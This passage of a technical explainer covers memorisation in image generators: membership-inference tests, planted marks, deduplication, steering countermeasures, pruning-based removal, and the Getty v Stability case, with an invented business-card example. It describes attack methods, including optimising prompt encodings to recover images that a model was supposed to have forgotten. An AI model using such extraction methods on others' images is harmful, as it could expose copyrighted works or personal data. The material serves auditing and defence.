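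Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100 photographs they had taken around San Francisco, and held back a similar photograph to pair with each one. Their classifier was 85% accurate and identified 74% of the training images at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. The 1% figure is imprecise because each round of testing had only about 40 non-member images, so a single false positive would give a rate of about 2.5%. The signal was weaker but still detectable when the tester used a different caption from the one in training.

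They also tested 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to reproduce, and found 90% of them at the same nominal rate. This was an easy case because the non-members were pictures that DALL·E 2 had made from the same captions. At a strength of 1, Stable Diffusion outputs the memorised image, which resembles the training image more than DALL·E's version does. The test can therefore detect images that extraction would also find, but this result doesn't show how it performs on the ordinary training images of a large model. The experiment with Midjourney, on ten well-known memorised images, has the same limitation.

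Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, change the caption instead of the starting image. They reason that training ties a range of similar captions to one picture, so rewording the caption should affect the output less if the image was in the training set. They use a language model to vary the caption's wording, style or content, generate ten pictures from each version, and measure how close the best results stay to the suspect image. On Stable Diffusion 1.2 to 1.5, without fine-tuning, the test reached an AUC of about 0.66 and found between 14% and 17% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

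### Results on large models

Those figures are modest, but most earlier tests do worse on large models under fair conditions. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) identified two flaws in the usual experiments. Many used models trained on each image hundreds of times, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on most of its images about once. Others took the members and non-members from different collections, so a test could succeed by telling the collections apart.

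They demonstrated the second flaw with a classifier that had no access to the generator. They trained it to separate Stable Diffusion's training images from photographs in MS-COCO, a research collection often used as the source of non-members. On new images, it correctly identified 90% of the members and wrongly identified 12% of the non-members as members. Two of the real membership tests did about as well, and the rest did worse.

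Liang and You then built a benchmark called CopyMark, which uses members and non-members from the same or similar sources. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUC of three tests based on denoising error fell to between 0.51 and 0.54. One of them, PIA, had scored 0.76 with MS-COCO as the source of non-members. Two other tests, which train a classifier on the model's internal gradients, kept some of their power. The better one flagged 70% of members in new data but also 27% of non-members, even though its threshold had produced no false alarms on the data used to set it. Gradients therefore seem to contain information about membership, but a positive result would multiply the odds of membership by only about 2.6.

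The tests published since then have improved on this only a little. Cha and colleagues compared several on a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they fine-tuned on 10,000 photographs, and on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 with matched members and non-members.

| Test | AUC, fine-tuned model | AUC, unmodified model | Members found at 5% false positives, unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error | 0.524 | 0.527 | 7.2% |
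| CLiD | 0.718 | 0.557 | 7.5% |
| Reworded captions | 0.519 | 0.571 | 11.2% |
| LoFIT | 0.935 | 0.602 | 10.1% |

The fine-tuned model was trained on each photograph about 32 times, which probably explains much of the difference between the first two columns. At a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result from LoFIT on the unmodified model only doubles the odds of membership. If the designer thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had used a certain photograph, a positive result would raise it to 67%.

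Membership tests are most useful on fine-tuned models. If a print shop has fine-tuned a generator on a few thousand customers' cards, a customer with access to the model and the original caption has a reasonable chance of detecting that their card was used. They would learn very little from testing the general model.

Results on the newest systems are even harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues also tested their method on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it scored 0.67, and on DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. They took the members from LAION-2B, the web collection, and the non-members from photographs released on Flickr after 1 January 2025. OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data, so the "members" for their systems are only images that the companies may have used. Qi and colleagues filtered the two groups until a classifier could barely distinguish them. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5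 the denoising error had an AUC of 0.42, and a related test scored 0.35. An uninformative test would score about 0.5, so these low scores suggest that the newer photographs were easier to denoise for some reason other than training. The two groups therefore still differed in a way that could affect any test.

### Why the false-positive rate needs a random choice

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests would not solve this problem. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a model trained without the image. Measuring that directly requires retraining the same model many times without the image, which no outsider can do with a large commercial system.

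The false-positive rate measured on other images can be very different from the rate for the disputed image. Suppose that a developer's model, if trained without image $x$, would have a very low error on $x$ half the time, because of randomness in training, but a high error on every other new image every time. A threshold test would then wrongly indicate that $x$ was in the training set half the time. But an accuser who has only the one finished model, and tests thousands of other new images on it, would measure a false-positive rate of zero.

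Choosing the comparison images more carefully also has limits. Images published after the model's training data were collected differ from older ones in subject and style. Images from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have collected a given website's pictures a year earlier, in which case none of the suspected images from that site were in the training set. An owner could compare a published work with unpublished versions of it, but publication itself changes the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without any of the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many other pages mention him. A famous poster could likewise be familiar to an image generator that trained on parodies and news photographs of it but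 never on the poster itself.

Their solution is for the owner to make the random choice before publishing. The owner draws the item $x$ at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of equally suitable alternatives, for instance by adding a random nine-digit code to each article. After the model comes out, the tester calculates its error on every alternative and accuses the developer only if the real one is among the $k$ lowest. If the model never trained on $x$ or anything influenced by it, then

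$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

This bound holds because, in any fixed model, at most $k$ of the alternatives can have the $k$ lowest errors, and a random choice made independently of the model lands on one of them with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. It holds however the developer trained the model, even if the model behaves strangely on some items. The test in the previous section, with its 99 control cards, has a similar formula, but the tester had to assume that the controls were comparable to the suspect, which the owner's random draw guarantees here.

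Despite this argument, ordinary membership tests still have some uses. A developer can hold back random images before training and measure the false-positive rate on them, and researchers can do the same with models they train themselves. It is harder to show that someone else's model was trained on a particular image, because an outsider cannot choose which images to hold back.

### Pooling many images

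The designer has 300 photographs, not one, and weak evidence from each can add up. Testing a whole collection at once is called dataset inference. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves with equal spread, and the images are independent, averaging the scores of $L$ images gives

$$\text{AUC}_L = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{L}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A test with an AUC of 0.60 on single images would reach 0.92 with 30 images and 0.99 with 100. Qi and colleagues saw this kind of improvement: with sets of 30 images, their test's AUC rose above 0.95. Another method, CDI, combines four membership tests and checks whether the collection's scores are statistically significant. Bohacek and Farid report that it detected between 25% and 100% of the collections it should have, at a 1% false-positive rate.

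Pooling amplifies a bias in the same way as a real signal. Suppose a model was trained on none of the designer's photographs but denoises them slightly better than the comparison images, perhaps because they have plainer backgrounds. If that gives an AUC of only 0.55 for single images, the same formula gives 0.75 for 30 images and 0.985 for 300. The designer would then have very convincing but false evidence that the model was trained on the photographs. Dataset inference therefore needs well-matched controls even more than a test on one image does, and Zhang and colleagues' objection applies fully to it.

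### Planted marks

An owner or auditor who can alter the images before training can add a random mark to each one. For *SolidMark*, researchers gave each training image a border in its own random shade of grey, then trained a model on them. To test an image, they gave the model its caption and the picture without the border, and had the model fill the border in. If the shade it chose was consistently closer to the original than chance would allow, the model must have stored it, because the shade can't be inferred from the picture. A border four pixels wide was enough for the test to work.

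The method's weakness is that a model can easily match a shade of grey by luck. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 images, and it came within 0.1 of the right shade, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,085 of them. If the shades were spread evenly, random guesses would come that close for about 950. With a tolerance of 0.005, the model succeeded on 68 images, compared with about 50 by chance. The model had apparently learned something about only a small share of the images, and the researchers did not subtract lucky guesses from their counts. The excess over chance at the strictest tolerance disappeared when they blurred the pictures slightly, which supports their view that the model was relying on fine detail.

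Chance matches also complicate their experiment on repeated images, in which each copy got a different shade and matching any one of them counted as a success. At a tolerance of 0.1, the success rate rose from 50% with two copies to 68% with five, but chance alone would raise it from about 36% to 67%. The strict tolerance gives much clearer evidence that repetition matters, because the rate rose from 10% to 36%, while chance alone would give only 2% to 5%.

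If each image gets its own mark, the model sees each mark only a few times. An owner with many images could put one random mark on all of them. Models readily learn marks that repeat over different pictures, as they did with the Getty Images watermark, and removing duplicates before training would not remove the mark, because the pictures differ. Something similar already works for text. The owner uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and uses the green ones slightly more often when writing. Zhang and colleagues report that a model trained on such text also uses green words more often, and that this is detectable even when only 5% of its training text is marked. In one example of marked text, 28 words were green where about nine would be expected, which would happen by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion.

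A shared mark identifies the collection, but not which of its images the developer used. A visible mark also spoils the images, and a developer could crop it out.

### Random numbers as marks

A printed number avoids the main weakness of a grey border, which is that a random guess is often close. About one random shade in five is within 0.1 of the right one, but a guess at seven random digits is right once in 10 million. The false-positive rate is also simple to calculate, because the alternatives are easy to list and were all equally likely. If nobody has a reason to repeat the number, a model is unlikely to have learned it elsewhere.

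Suppose the designer's software printed a different random specimen number on each of the 300 cards before they went online, always with the same area code. For each photograph, the tester makes 1,000 versions, one with the real number and 999 with other random ones. The tester reprints the real number too, because small differences in printing or compression could otherwise distinguish it from the others. The tester then measures the model's denoising error on every version, using the same caption and noise draws, and ranks the versions by error.

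If the developer did not use the photographs, each real number is equally likely to take any rank, so about 30 of the 300 should be in the lowest tenth. In this invented test, 51 are. The chance of at least that many is about 1 in 8,000. The result doesn't depend on matched photographs or on any assumption about how the model works, but it does not prove that the developer took the photographs from the designer's own website, because copies with the same numbers may have been on other sites.

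A negative result would be much weaker evidence, because a model may store nothing about such small digits even if it trained on every card. Nobody appears to have run the planted-number experiment proposed earlier, which could show how many repetitions a model needs to memorise a number.

Some numbers that nobody planted can serve almost as well. An order number on a photographed receipt is often close to random, and if it appears in only one picture, the tester can rank it among alternatives in the same way. Sequential order numbers, however, have fewer plausible alternatives than their length suggests. Telephone numbers are less suitable because they often appear in many places. A phone company may have assigned a plumber's number more or less at random, but the plumber then puts it on a website, a van and several directories. If the model ranks that number first, the training data probably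 included it somewhere, but not necessarily in the photograph under test. A placeholder such as 123-456-7890 is useless because it was not chosen at random.

If a model outputs an unplanted number, the tester can apply the same logic without measuring any errors. Zhang and colleagues treat extraction as a form of ranking test, in which the false-positive rate is roughly the number of attempts divided by the number of equally plausible outputs. The tester in the running example already had the stock photograph's number before generating 1,000 cards, and it appeared on 137 of them. If the generator had invented the last seven digits each time, the chance of seeing that number even once would have been about 1,000 in 8 million, or 1 in 8,000.

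## Reducing reproduction, and checking that the reduction is real

In the invented example of the plumber's business card, the generator stored a stock photograph that about 400 print shops use, and it reproduces the photograph's telephone number for people who never supplied it. Cleaning the training data to stop this would help only the next model. For the current model, the developer can intervene during generation, check the finished pictures, or try to remove the photograph from the weights.

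### Cleaning the training data

Internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images verbatim. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 prompts from its training data and ranked them by their similarity to the matching training images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* attributes the copying to images that appeared many times in the data.

Removing near-duplicates has since become common. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues converted the training images to SSCD vectors, sorted them into 16,000 groups, and used the groups to find duplicates. If the groups are about equal in size, comparing images only within a group cuts the work by a factor of about 16,000, but it misses duplicates that land in different groups. They also measured how much data each similarity threshold would remove, because a lower threshold catches more copies but also discards more images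 that are only similar.

With one copy of the stock photograph left instead of 400, the ideal denoiser in the earlier calculation would draw that card about 0.01% of the time instead of 4%.

Removing duplicate images can still leave groups of images with very similar captions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying*, Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on deduplicated data, still copied some images from such groups.

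Duplicate removal also works poorly for text. SSCD would probably class two business cards with the same layout but different numbers as duplicates, so the filter would discard one of them. That reduces copying of the layout, but it also removes varied lettering that the model could learn from. The filter can also miss a repeated telephone number if the photographs containing it look different enough. To keep a model from reproducing such numbers, a developer could read the text in every training image, count how often each long digit string occurs, and blur or drop the strings that recur. None of the model reports discussed here describes such a step.

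Varied captions for a repeated image reduced copying in the experiments described earlier, but a detailed caption unique to one image increased it. For images of text, a caption that transcribes the lettering may also help, because the network can then lower its training loss by using the digits in the caption instead of storing them. Staniszewski and colleagues trained the three text-related attention layers of Stable Diffusion XL on 74,285 pictures captioned with their own text. In an editing test, the match between requested and rendered words rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not measure copying, but they found that training all of the attention layers in the same way eventually made the output much less varied, which is a risk for a print shop that fine-tunes a whole model on its customers' cards.

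Filtering out watermarked pictures and personal documents is simple in principle, and may be why DALL·E produced no Getty Images marks in the test described earlier. Most web images contain some text, though, so a filter that removed every picture with writing would leave the model unable to spell. A narrower filter could look for identity cards, medical forms and bank cards, but it would miss a telephone number on the side of a van.

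### Changing how the model trains

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, propose skipping images during training if the model appears to have memorised them. When a model has memorised an image, adding that image's caption changes its noise prediction unusually strongly. The training program can measure this change for each image and skip those above a threshold. To test the method, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 120,000 ordinary images plus 200 images repeated 200 times each. Skipping reduced copying and harmed prompt-following less than adding random words to the captions did. The extra prediction for each image lengthened training by about 10%, from nine hours to ten.

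Another option is to train on corrupted images. A network that sees a training image only with noise already mixed in cannot learn the fine detail underneath. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 10,000 captioned images. Alone, it barely reduced copying, because the model still retrieved images through their captions. It worked well only when combined with methods that weaken the link between image and caption. Noise hides small lettering before large shapes, so this training should prevent copying of telephone numbers better than copying of layouts. For the same reason, it could also make the model worse at drawing letters.

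Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The training program limits how far any single image can move the weights at each step and adds random noise to the total. For any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one image, and any set $S$ of possible trained models, the procedure $A$ satisfies

$$P[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

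where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. It follows that a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most about 2.7% of members when $\varepsilon$ is 1. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

The differential privacy guarantee covers each dataset entry separately, so if the same photograph occurs 400 times, its protection weakens to $400\varepsilon$, which is worthless even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A developer would therefore still need to remove duplicates first. The added noise also lowers picture quality, and no developer of a leading text-to-image generator appears to report training one this way.

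### Detecting trigger prompts

The crudest control on a deployed model is to block words in prompts. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its generator from producing pictures like the famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues point out that other prompts still produced them.

Their own detector uses the same warning sign as the training method. For a prompt $p$, it averages over the denoising steps the size of the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction:

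$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\rVert$$

Here $e_p$ is the encoded prompt and $e_\emptyset$ the encoded empty prompt. Guidance computes both predictions anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. Wen and colleagues compared 500 prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1 with 2,000 other prompts. After one step of one picture, which took 0.2 seconds, the detector caught 76% of the trigger prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. With ten steps it caught 94%. Comparing 16 finished pictures with one another took about 40 seconds and caught 52%.

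At those rates, most flagged prompts would be harmless if trigger prompts are rare. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 triggered copying, then among a million prompts the one-step detector would catch 76 of the 100 trigger prompts and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged prompt would annoy many users for each copy it prevented, so a service would do better to change how it generates those pictures.

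Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, tested a countermeasure applied only to flagged prompts. On 500 trigger prompts, treating every one reduced the average SSCD similarity to the training images from 0.55 to 0.21. Treating only those flagged by Wen and colleagues' detector, at a 5% false-positive rate, reduced it to 0.35, about 59% of the full effect. The detector apparently missed more of the prompts than its original test suggested, but the quality score for ordinary prompts hardly changed.

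The detector can also identify which words trigger the copying. Wen and colleagues calculate how strongly each token would have to change to shrink $d$. In their examples, changing the two highest-ranked tokens stopped the copying, while extensive changes to the rest did not. Some of the triggers were punctuation marks or trivial words that a person would be unlikely to suspect.

### Steering away from the stored image

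The simplest countermeasure is to add random words to the prompt, but a service can also add instructions. In *Safer Prompts*, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 67 captions that had led Stable Diffusion 2 to produce pictures very similar to training images, and generated 75 new pictures from each. With the plain caption, 41% of the pictures had a CLIP similarity above 0.85 to a training image. A long prompt with instructions to include novel elements and check the work cut this to 10%, but the pictures were clearly less visually appealing. Instructions that only said what to avoid reduced it to 35%.

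The self-check cannot have caused the improvement, because an image generator cannot review its output, and the instruction to do so probably fell beyond the text encoder's 77-token limit. The added words may simply have diluted the caption, as random words do. Reißinger and colleagues did not test neutral padding of the same length, which would distinguish the two explanations.

Wen and colleagues instead adjust the encoded prompt, $e_p$, before generating. They nudge it to reduce the size of the text-conditional prediction at the first step, and stop at a chosen target so that the prompt keeps most of its meaning. This takes at most ten adjustments and six seconds per prompt.

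Kim and No found that repeated end-of-text markers in the padding trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they propose a change that needs even less computation. They fill the unused positions with exclamation marks and blank out the one remaining end marker. On memorised prompts, this reduced similarity to the original copies to 0.08, and pictures from different seeds became visibly different again. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the score for prompt-following fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. The change needs no detector, but it helps only with encoders that pad prompts in this way.

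A related method, from *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, removes attention from the end marker and the padding and increases it on the start marker. It works well on exact copies but less well on templates because, as *You Don't Need All That Attention* found, attention to the end marker is not unusually high when a model reproduces a template. Other tokens attract the attention, and they differ between prompts.

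The latter paper's method, GUARD, therefore looks for the tokens afresh at every step. It flags any token whose peak attention lies more than about three standard deviations above the average and turns down the attention to it. This gives a second, safer prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon^+$, alongside the ordinary one, $\epsilon^-$. GUARD steers towards the safer prediction and away from the ordinary one:

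$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s(\epsilon^+ - \epsilon_\emptyset) - r(\epsilon^- - \epsilon_\emptyset)$$

where $\epsilon_\emptyset$ is the prediction without a prompt, and $s$ and $r$ set the strength of the pull and the push. The model makes the three predictions together in one batch.

The paper compared several methods only on strongly memorised prompts, because every method looks good on easy cases. The numbers below are average SSCD similarities to the training image.

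| Method | Exact copies, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Templates, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Templates, Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random words | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Attention rescaling | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GUARD | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

None of the methods stopped Stable Diffusion 1.4 from reproducing templates. The template results may be the most relevant to the plumber's card, because its number sits in a shared layout.

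The table also does not show how much each method weakened prompt-following, so a developer cannot rank the methods from similarity scores alone. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the least copying while keeping the prompt-following score no more than 15% below a reference level. For exact copies, that level was the model's score of 0.30 on a sample of its training data, which is lower than its 0.35 on the memorised prompts. GUARD reduced the 0.35 to 0.27, a fall of about 23%. Differences in settings probably also explain why papers disagree. Kim and No got a similarity of 0.51 with the adjusted prompt encoding, against 0.12 in the table, but in their test the pictures followed the prompt about as well as with their own method.

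Joo and colleagues try to reduce copying while preserving more of the prompt's influence. In each attention layer, they spread attention over neighbouring tokens during the first few steps, which disrupts the concentrated pattern that retrieves the image. They then double the weight of the prompt's own words and cut that of the padding to a tenth. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, similarity fell from 0.55 to 0.21 and prompt-following from 0.30 to 0.27. Without further tuning, the same settings reduced template copies in DeepFloyd IF from 56 to 29 of 144 pictures, but predicted human preference for the pictures also fell sharply.

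Their method weakens guidance and changes its direction, and their most useful experiment tested each change alone. Weakening guidance without changing its direction reduced similarity only from 0.55 to 0.50, while changing its direction at the original strength reduced it to 0.34. A large text-conditional prediction is therefore a good sign of memorisation, but shrinking it without changing its direction does little to reduce similarity.

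### Requested text and remembered text

None of these papers appears to have checked whether the generator could still render text correctly. They measure prompt-following, appearance and variety, and a business card with one wrong digit would score as well on all three as a correct one. This is a serious gap because the countermeasures interfere with the attention that carries requested text into the picture.

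GUARD might wrongly flag a quoted company name as a trigger, since quoted words attract a lot of attention in the area where they will appear. Joo and colleagues' smoothing could mix up neighbouring digits. At the widest setting reported above, a token keeps only about a tenth of its own attention, and the rest goes to tokens several places away. The smoothing stops after five of fifty steps, before small lettering settles, so the damage may be slight. It would be easy to measure by generating cards with fresh random numbers in the prompt, with and without the countermeasure, and counting the correct ones.

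An ideal control would suppress only remembered strings and leave requested ones alone. Staniszewski and colleagues made a promising start by tracing requested text to a few attention layers, which they used to keep offensive words out of pictures. A language model replaces the offensive word in the prompt, and only those layers receive the new version, while the rest of the network receives the original. On 400 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3, this reduced a toxicity score for the rendered text to 0.018, compared with 0.407 when the model was asked to avoid the word. Replacing the word throughout the network lowered the score slightly further, to 0.015, but changed the rest of the picture more.

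That method replaces a known offending string in the prompt, so it cannot remove a memorised telephone number that the prompt does not contain. The same layers could still be used to test whether such a number is produced in the same way as requested text. The tester would give them a prompt with no lettering, or with a different number, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the old number still appeared in the image, it probably did not come through those layers. Nobody appears to have tried this with a memorised string, and the layers have so far been located only for requested words.

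A service can also make sure the prompt specifies every string the image should contain. If a user asks for a business card without giving a phone number, the model that rewrites the prompt can add one from the range reserved for fiction, so the generator has a number to copy. This does not remove memorised numbers from the generator, but it should make the generator less likely to produce them.

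### Checking the finished picture

A service can compare each finished picture with the training set and withhold close matches. Reißinger and colleagues consider this infeasible for very large collections. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) makes the comparison on a smaller scale, for a generator that might copy because it starts from similar real images instead of pure noise. It finds each picture's highest SSCD similarity to any image in the collection, then scores the real, held-out image for the same prompt in the same way to show how similar a new picture would be. A service could set its threshold from such held-out images instead of using the 0.5 from another study.

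The paper also shows that a good quality score doesn't rule out copying. For one of its models, simply returning the nearest stored image instead of generating one scored 14.03 on FID, the standard quality measure. The researchers note that copying would improve a model's score.

Copy detection can recognise the stock photograph's layout but not its digits, so numbers need a separate check:

1. Read all the text in the picture with character-recognition software.
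2. Remove every string that also occurs in the full input, including the rewritten prompt, reference pictures and search results. Allow one or two wrong digits, since both the generator and the reader make mistakes.
3. Test what remains against patterns for telephone numbers, bank cards and identity numbers.
4. Exempt reserved and placeholder numbers, and compare the rest with a list of numbers known to recur in the training images.

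The last step, checking numbers against a list of recurring ones, prevents most false alarms. Nearly every business card carries a telephone number, and an invented number fits the pattern as well as a copied one, so withholding every match to the pattern would block almost all cards for which the user gave no number. If the list holds 10,000 numbers and all 6.4 billion valid numbers are equally likely, only about 1.6 invented numbers per million cards would match it by chance. The list would miss a number that the model had learned from a single picture. It is also a collection of personal data that the developer has to protect.

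### Removing an image from the weights

All the controls on generation leave the stored image in the model. They may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can switch them off. Developers of open models therefore want to remove the image itself.

*Finding NeMo* suggested that copying might be easy to stop. Its method compares the activity of cross-attention neurons on memorised and ordinary prompts, picks out the unusually active ones, and tests which of them affect copying. Switching off the small set that did stopped most copying. A second method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size and the activity that reaches it, and deletes the highest-scoring 1%.

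The same five researchers behind *Finding NeMo*, joined by Antoni Kowalczuk, who also led the prefix attack on autoregressive generators, then found a flaw in the idea. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, asked whether some other input could bring the images back. They started from the encoded prompt $y$ of a memorised image and adjusted it to improve the pruned model's predictions for that image:

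$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\nabla_y\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the memorised image with noise added and $\eta$ is the step size. After 50 adjustments, they generated ten pictures and counted the image as still memorised if any picture scored above 0.7 on SSCD.

| Model | Images copied with original prompts | Images copied with adjusted encodings |
|---|---|---|
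| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 98% | not reported |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | not reported | 2% |

The adjusted encoding could in principle carry the picture itself, since it consists of 59,136 numbers and the latent of a 512-pixel image has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this on images that the model had not memorised. Fifty adjustments almost never reproduced them, and reliable reproduction took more than 500. For images that NeMo had supposedly removed, a single adjustment brought back 73%. The pruned model must therefore have kept most of the information.

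They also argue that no small set of weights holds an image. They started from 100 random encodings and reached the same memorised picture every time, but the final encodings were spread widely. Different encodings produced quite different activity inside the network, so a pruning method would choose different weights depending on which encoding it started from. Deleting 10% of the weights with Wanda removed the images but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

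Their alternative fine-tunes the whole network. It repeatedly searches for encodings that reproduce a memorised image, then trains the model to generate a substitute from them with similar content but different details. Ordinary images are mixed in to preserve the model's general ability. After five passes, only one heavily duplicated image, 2% of the set, could still be recovered, and image quality measured by FID had not fallen. Training only a small set of added weights with LoRA did not work.

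This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can remove a known image from a finished model, but the removal was tested against the same search used in training, and a different attack might do better. The developer also needs a list of the memorised images, which is hard to compile for a large model. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove memorised images. Majhi and Bagchi certified 36 images as memorised in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their audit also certified 29 of them in RealisticVision 5.1, a model fine-tuned from version 1.5.

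Pruning still has some value. The attack on NeMo requires the memorised image and direct access to the text encoding, and an ordinary user who types prompts has neither. An existing attack designed to revive deleted concepts failed to recover the images. *Unconsciously Forget* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also had some success with pruning, in this case to stop a model from producing recognisable celebrities and comic characters. It removed parts of FLUX that the model did not need for 256 neutral prompts, without specifying what to forget. A vision-language model then recognised the requested celebrity or character much less often, for example in 17% of celebrity pictures instead of 43%. A stronger version reduced this to 5% but made ordinary pictures noticeably worse. Recognisable characters are a broader target than one stored photograph, and the paper did not try to recover them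 with adjusted encodings.

### Auditing a mitigation

Most of these papers measure success by how far an average similarity score falls. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi instead repeated their calibrated audit with each of several countermeasures switched on, including when they generated the control pictures. The right-hand column uses the simpler rule that flags an image if any of its pictures scores above 0.5.

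| Countermeasure | Certified images, of the original 36 | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule, of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
| Four random words | 11 | 22 |
| Four random numbers | 10 | 22 |
| Attention rescaling | 6 | 17 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding, standard setting | 0 | 21 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding, stronger setting | 0 | 9 |

The improvement is real, since the typical similarity of all 36 images fell by 0.26 to 0.43 under every countermeasure, while the controls moved by less than 0.01. But the two columns differ in how they rank the countermeasures. Adjusting the encoding at the standard setting removes all reproduction according to the audit and attention rescaling does not, yet attention rescaling leaves fewer images under the simpler rule.

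The audit uses the median similarity of a prompt's pictures, which ignores occasional copies. If one picture in ten is a copy, the chance that copies make up the majority of 21 pictures, and so move the median, is about one in a million. An image can therefore disappear from the audit while the model still reproduces it regularly. Among the images that the simpler rule still flagged, typically between 4.5% and 15% of the pictures had a similarity above 0.5, which is a lot of copies for a service with many users.

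An audit also covers only the prompts it tries. Random words, attention changes and adjusted encodings leave the weights unchanged, so another prompt may still reproduce the image, and reproduction returns if the countermeasure is switched off. *Finding Dori* found that even in pruned models, failure with the original prompt is weak evidence that the image is gone. "Undetected" therefore means that one test, with one set of prompts and one measure, no longer distinguishes the image from its controls. To support a claim that an image has gone, a developer should also test for occasional copies, use reworded prompts and, if the weights will be public, search for encodings that recover it.

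For the plumber's card, suppose that the developer switches on attention-based steering and the tester repeats the earlier experiments. The results are invented.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Listing title: cards with the stored number | 118 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Complete caption: cards with the stored number | 31 of 50 | 3 of 500 |
| Random number in the prompt: cards that show it correctly | 45 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

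With the listing title, the number no longer appears, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. With the complete caption, it still appears, but rarely. If the generator invented the last seven digits each time, even one match in 500 cards would occur by chance in only about one in 16,000 such tests.

The earlier test with 99 control cards might now miss it, because a placeholder could easily appear three times in 500 on several of the controls. But the tester knew the stored number before generating the new cards, so they can count only that number.

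The last row shows that steering also reduced the share of requested numbers rendered correctly, from 90% to 72%, with a 95% interval for the drop of about 3 to 33 percentage points. A print shop's customers would notice these errors long before they noticed a stranger's telephone number on three cards in 500. The developer could apply the steering only to prompts that contain no number, or supply a reserved number for those prompts and leave the model's attention unchanged. Either approach would avoid affecting users who typed their own number. The next version of the model could also train on data with one copy of the photograph instead of 400.

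## How courts and regulators treat reproduced watermarks and stored works

In the invented example of the plumber's business card, steering reduced how often the stored telephone number appeared to three cards in 500, but the number remained in the model. The legal consequences depend on what the generator copied. Trade mark law covers brand names and logos that appear in pictures. Copyright law covers photographs and designs, and may also cover a model that stores them. Copyright does not protect a ten-digit telephone number, but the number can be personal data.

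No court appears to have ruled on a telephone number copied from a training image. The closest case about rendered text is Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, which the High Court in London decided on 4 November 2025.

### How often the watermarks appeared

Getty puts a grey banner reading "Getty Images" or "iStock" across its preview pictures. It argued that Stable Diffusion infringed its trade marks by generating pictures with the same banners for UK users. The High Court of Justice judgment *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) contains 120 paragraphs on whether any ordinary UK user had ever received such a picture. Because Stability did not argue that the marks were too rare to matter, Getty only had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each version of the model had produced one.

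The most vivid evidence came from messages written at the time. Shortly before the first release, a Stability employee reported a watermark in about one in 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In September 2022 a user warned the company that prompts containing "vector art" very often produced repeated iStock marks. About two weeks later another user told Getty about a prompt that put the iStock mark on well over half the results. These rates apply to particular subjects and phrases, so they do not show how often the marks appeared overall.

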